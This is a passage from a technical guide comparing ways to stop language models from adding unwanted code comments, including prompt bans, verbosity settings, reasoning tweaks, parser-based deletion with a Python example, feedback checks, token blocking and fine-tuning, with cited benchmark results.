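| Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 2025 | 2,400 characters | 1,200 characters |
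| Gemini 2.5 Pro, May 2025 | 1,700 characters | 1,400 characters |

In a sample from the May version, comments fell from five to two. One remaining comment was a placeholder, which both prompts had asked for, and the other was the edit note "added". The longer answer also changed how the app sorts the items, so some of the text missing from the shorter answer was unrequested code. Liang reports only one output for each combination, so chance could explain much of the difference.

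Neither prompt banned comments outright, but Pan and colleagues tested one that did, along with one that allowed a short comment per logical block. The ban removed more comments than the limit but also lowered pass@1 more, by an average of 3.2 points across the 14 models, compared with 1.7 under the limit. GPT-5.4-Nano lost 13.6 points under the ban and only 2.6 under the limit. Because the loss varies so much between models, Pan and colleagues recommend running a model with and without the ban before choosing a policy.

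Developers often advise users to state what they want instead of what they don't want. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* replaces "Do not use markdown in your response" with a request for flowing paragraphs. For comments, the equivalent might be "Every line of the file should be executable code". Anthropic offers no measurements for this advice, and its sample instructions include prohibitions, such as one against adding comments to code the model didn't change. Tsuchida and colleagues found that Sonnet 5 followed a rule far more often in its positive form, but that rule required a comment rather than forbidding one. But Liang found that a prompt that included the prohibition "Do NOT output full code" helped with Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, which both tended to return whole files.

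Anthropic also recommends giving a reason for a rule. In its example, the improved prompt bans ellipses because a speech program will read the answer aloud. A user who bans comments could add that a build check rejects any file containing them. The model could then infer whether the ban covers cases the user forgot to mention.

Repeating a rule seems to matter less than it used to. Anthropic says earlier Claude models sometimes needed repetition and were more likely to follow instructions near the end of their input. It has since removed repeated instructions about tools from Claude Code's system prompt. For Opus 5, however, Anthropic still suggests repeating a request for conciseness in a short reminder near the end of a long system prompt.

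Repeating an instruction doesn't resolve its conflict with another instruction. In transcripts of its own use of Claude Code, Anthropic found both "DO NOT add comments" and "leave documentation as appropriate" in a single request. Removing one of these would probably help more than repeating the other.

### Verbosity and effort settings

Some developers provide a setting for the length of replies. OpenAI's *GPT-5 New Params and Tools* describes a verbosity parameter that can be low, medium (the default) or high, where low means minimal prose. A programmer can change it without rewriting the prompt. But OpenAI presents it as a hint about how expansive a reply should be, so it isn't a substitute for a ban. The guide was written for GPT-5, so it's worth checking that a newer model accepts the parameter.

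Effort settings are a poor way to shorten an answer. Anthropic warns that lowering effort on Opus 5 can reduce thinking without reliably shortening what the user sees. The share of comments in code written by o3-mini and o4-mini also barely changed with effort.

### Changing the reasoning

Li and colleagues tested four ways to recover the compliance that models lost when a prompt told them to reason step by step:

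- **Examples:** The prompt included three or four worked examples, each with reasoning and an answer that met every constraint.
- **Self-reflection:** The model reviewed its reasoning and answer, then kept or revised the answer.
- **Self-selection:** The model first decided from the instruction alone whether it needed to reason.
- **Classifier:** A separate model, trained for each model in the test, made that decision.

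The averages below come from their IFEval results for 13 models. Changes are relative to always reasoning, and the last row is for prompts that didn't ask for reasoning.

| Remedy | Average change in compliance | Models that improved |
|---|---|---|
| Examples | −8.9 points | 6 |
| Self-reflection | +4.2 points | 10 |
| Self-selection | −0.7 points | 9 |
| Classifier | +4.9 points | 11 |
| No request to reason | +5.6 points | 12 |

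On average, leaving out the request to reason worked better than any of the four remedies. The classifier came closest, but it needs training data for each model. Li and colleagues also trained it on half of the prompts and evaluated it on the other half, so its results may not cover the same prompts as the results for the other remedies.

Li and colleagues call the gains from examples modest, but five models lost more than 20 percentage points, including Llama 3.1 70B, which fell from 77.3% to 44.5%. Anthropic, by contrast, describes examples as one of the most reliable ways to control format. Li and colleagues' examples may have been too long, since each contained an instruction, a chain of thought and an answer. A program without comments would be a much shorter example, but nobody appears to have tested one alongside an instruction not to write comments.

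Self-reflection worked well for some models. It raised Qwen2.5-7B's score from 57.7% to 74.3%, above the 63.6% the model reached without reasoning. But two of the smallest models lost about five points, and most models did worse on the more complex instructions in ComplexBench. The method also requires the model to generate a second response, and a model told to remove its comments could change working code too.

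With self-selection, models often chose to reason when it didn't help. Mixtral 8x7B lost 23.3 points, while three Llama models showed no change.

Users of current models may not be able to turn thinking off. According to Anthropic, it is always on in several Claude models, including Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1. Users can turn it off in Opus 5 at most effort settings, but Anthropic warns that the model then occasionally puts internal tags in its visible answer. Turning off thinking to get cleaner output could thus add another kind of unwanted text.

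Fu and colleagues left the reasoning in place and put the instruction closer to the answer. When a model reached the end of its chain of thought, they added "Wait" and then the original constraint, and the model continued from there.

| Model | Met all constraints | With the repeated constraint | Correct answers | With the repeated constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 17.1% | 21.7% | 31.7% | 22.4% |
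| Qwen3-32B | 43.8% | 59.3% | 70.0% | 63.8% |

For Qwen3-32B, this means that 65 more of the 420 answers met every constraint and 26 fewer were correct. Fu and colleagues call the loss of accuracy modest, which is reasonable for this model but not for Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B. That model's rate of meeting individual constraints rose by only 0.9 points, while its accuracy fell by 21.9 points.

This method requires writing into the model's chain of thought, which is possible with open models but generally not with hosted ones. A harness could do something similar by repeating the ban after each tool result, shortly before the model writes its next edit. For long sessions with Fable 5.1, Anthropic recommends such reminders about running several tools at once, but how reminders affect comments is unknown.

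### Deleting comments afterwards

Deleting comments afterward has an advantage over banning them when the comments help the model plan. If writing a comment in a Two-Sum solution led the model to put two lines in the right order, a script can delete the comment without changing that order. Under a ban, the model has to get the order right without it.

Pan and colleagues didn't test deleting comments after the code is written, but this would have avoided the drop in GPT-5.4-Nano's score when comments were banned, because Python ignores comments. A user could even ask for detailed comments, which raised that model's score by 5.8 points, and then delete them.

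The user still pays for the deleted tokens. In a session with several edits, the model also loses comments that might have helped it later, but it has fewer comments to imitate and can't be misled by stale ones.

A script that deletes comments during a session can also make the agent's edits fail. If the agent has to quote the old text exactly, the quotation won't match if it includes a comment deleted since the agent last read the file. Running the script at the end of the session or just before a commit avoids this.

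### Tagged comments

The developer who couldn't stop Claude 3.7 and Gemini 2.5 Pro from commenting deletes the comments afterward. A context file instructs the model to begin each comment with "AI:", and a script then uses a search pattern to delete every comment with that tag. The script leaves comments written by people in place and doesn't need an earlier version of the file to identify them.

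The developer reports that the models tag their comments consistently, but gives no count. In McMillan's study, the agent omitted a required marker from more than a third of functions, so some models would probably leave some comments untagged.

The search pattern itself also needs care. The developer's pattern can remove the line breaks on both sides of a comment. If another comment stands directly above the tagged one, the next line of code becomes part of it:

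```text
Before:
// Check permissions
// AI: Guests cannot edit, so exit early
if (guest) return;

After:
// Check permissionsif (guest) return;
```

The program no longer checks for guests. When a line contains only a tagged comment, a safer pattern deletes the whole line and just one of the line breaks around it.

### Removal with a parser

A total ban doesn't need tags. The tokenizer that finds comments for a measurement also gives their positions, so a short script can remove them:

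```python
import io, tokenize

KEEP = ("#!", "# noqa", "# type:", "# fmt:")

def strip_comments(source):
    lines = io.StringIO(source).readlines()
    reader = io.StringIO(source).readline
    for t in tokenize.generate_tokens(reader):
        if t.type == tokenize.COMMENT and not t.string.startswith(KEEP):
            row, col = t.start
            lines[row - 1] = lines[row - 1][:col].rstrip() + "\n"
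    return "".join(lines)
```

The function leaves blank lines where comments took up a whole line, and a code formatter can tidy these up. In an existing file, the script should delete only the comments that the agent added.

Python discards comments when it parses a program, so a second script can parse the file before and after deletion and compare the results. If they match, the executable code is the same. This check doesn't protect comments that other tools read, so the function needs the list of exceptions called `KEEP`. The list varies by project, and the reliable way to find a missing entry is to rerun the linter, type checker and build after deletion.

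The function leaves docstrings alone. Deleting them is riskier than deleting other comments:

- A function whose body is only a docstring is valid Python, but removing the docstring leaves an empty body and a syntax error. The script has to insert `pass`.
- Programs that display docstrings as help text lose that text.
- Python's `doctest` module runs examples inside docstrings as tests, so deleting a docstring can silently delete a test.

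If the user wants docstrings removed too, the script should treat them separately and run the tests afterwards.

Prose outside the code is easier to remove. If the answer contains a single code block, a script can keep the block and discard the rest. This may also discard a useful warning, so an application should save the full answer. Anthropic recommends telling the model to respond "without preamble" and removing any introduction that still appears.

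### Checks that send the file back

A harness can check a file after each edit and return it to the agent with a list of the lines that contain unrequested comments, instead of deleting the comments itself. The agent can then rewrite code that would be hard to understand without its comment, for example by choosing a better variable name.

Kwon and colleagues tested a simple form of this with instructions about the chain of thought. If a script found that the reasoning had broken a rule, they gave the model the question, its earlier output and a message that it hadn't followed the instructions. The second attempt raised average compliance by 16.6 points, but no model reached 45%.

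The feedback may have contributed only a small part of that gain. Initial compliance averaged 15.6%, so retrying without feedback could have added up to about 13 points. Kwon and colleagues also note that the models often reasoned more briefly the second time, which helped them meet word limits.

A check for comments can give much more precise feedback, such as "line 14 contains a new comment". The harness should still limit the number of attempts, because each one requires another generation and the agent may keep failing. The check should also confirm that the agent hasn't deleted older comments to pass. After the last attempt, the harness can delete any new comments that remain.

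If all comments are banned, deleting them takes less work and is more reliable than sending the file back. Sending it back makes more sense when only redundant comments are banned, because a person or a second model has to decide which ones should go. Any mistakes in that decision lead to unnecessary edits.

### Blocking comment markers

Software can also prevent comments while the model is writing. Before each token is chosen, the software sets the score of every token that would start a comment to minus infinity, which makes its probability zero. The remaining probabilities then grow proportionally to add up to 100%. If `#` had a probability of 60% and the first token of the next statement had 30%, blocking `#` raises that token's probability to 75%.

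Blocking `#` keeps a model from writing some valid programs, because strings may contain it, a web page may need the color `#ffffff`, and a C program normally begins with lines such as `#include`. Blocking `//` rules out web addresses in strings and integer division in Python. The list of blocked tokens is also long, because a model's vocabulary usually contains many tokens that combine a comment marker with spaces or other characters. Even with all of those blocked, the model can still produce `//` from two separate `/` tokens.

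A better version tracks the programming language's grammar as the model writes and blocks a marker only where it would begin a comment. It must also allow functional comments and not block markers in the chain of thought.

Even then, the model can put explanations elsewhere. It could add print statements, choose a name like `number_needed_to_reach_target`, or write a sentence in an unused string, which is only a comment in another form. Long names may not be a bad result, since descriptive names worked better than comments in the early study of math programs.

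Blocking comments prevents the model from using one as a plan, so it would probably reduce accuracy as much as a ban that the model obeys. The drop could be larger in a model that normally ignores the ban, because the software would often force it to continue with a less likely token. No published test appears to have measured this.

A related method, called prefilling, prevents greetings by writing the start of the answer for the model, such as the first line of the program. Starting with the Claude 4.6 models, Anthropic no longer supports prefilling the last turn and recommends instructions or a structured output format instead.

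### Training the model to comply

Kwon and colleagues also trained GPT-OSS-20B to follow rules about its chain of thought. They collected the model's own reasoning, edited it to obey a rule (for example, by deleting the commas), and trained the model to imitate the edited versions.

| Training examples | Reasoning that followed the rule | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11% | 77% |
| 238 | 27% | 73% |
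| 953 | 44% | 68% |

Compliance quadrupled, but accuracy fell by nine points. Kwon and colleagues attribute the drop to overfitting, since the training questions differed from the test questions. Training and testing used the same six kinds of rules, so the experiment doesn't show whether the model would follow a new kind.

A developer could create similar training data for a ban on comments by using a parser to remove comments from a model's own programs, then pairing the results with prompts that contain the ban. The data should also include prompts that ask for comments, or the model might learn to stop commenting entirely.

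Reinforcement learning can reward compliance directly. *VerIF* (2025) uses scripts to check simple constraints and a reasoning model to judge the rest. A model trained with both followed every constraint in 84.5% of IFEval prompts, compared with 76.2% when trained without the scripts and 74.7% when trained without the judge.

The training data in *VerIF* covered only five types of constraint, yet compliance also improved on most other types in IFEval. An exception was the type that governs how an answer begins and ends, which is the type most like a ban on surrounding prose.

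*Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (2025) gives less reason for optimism about new instructions. It introduces the benchmark IFBench to test how well models follow them, and finds that most models have overfitted to a small set of constraints. IFBench's 58 constraints deliberately differ from those in training data, according to *Bootstrapping Exploration with Group-Level Natural Language Feedback in Reinforcement Learning* (2026). The IFEval types that were new in *VerIF* were probably closer to its training data, which would explain why the gains carried over to them.

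Training on word limits and keywords may therefore do little to make a model obey a ban on comments. But developers can train on the ban directly, because a parser can detect comments. The main risk is that the model learns to move its explanations into strings, as it might when software blocks comment markers.

### Choosing a remedy

Most of these remedies can work together. For a project that wants no explanatory comments, the best default is to delete them with a parser. A ban in the prompt is also worth adding if it saves tokens without lowering accuracy.

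| Remedy | Evidence | Cost | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban in the prompt | Controlled test of 14 models on short Python programs | Up to 14.5 points of pass@1, and some models keep commenting | Models that don't rely on their comments |
| "Be concise" or low verbosity | One small trial, developers' documentation | May remove useful explanation | Shortening prose when some is welcome |
| Self-reflection | 13 models on general constraints | A second generation, worse results in some small models | Rules that require judgment |
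| Less reasoning | 13 models on general constraints | May reduce accuracy on hard problems, unavailable in some models | Simple edits |
| Repeating the rule after the reasoning | Three models on math problems | 6 to 22 points fewer correct answers | Open models, when format matters most |
| Tagging and deletion | One developer's report | Misses untagged comments | Files with human comments to keep |
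| Deletion with a parser | How programming languages treat comments, no direct trial | No savings in tokens, a list of exceptions | Total bans |
| Checks that return the file | Six models, with rules about reasoning | Another generation after each failure | Bans on redundant comments |
| Blocked comment markers | No direct test | Can break valid code or move explanation elsewhere | Experiments with open models |
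| Training | One fine-tuned model, reinforcement learning on general constraints | Computing time, possible loss of accuracy | Developers who can train on the ban itself |
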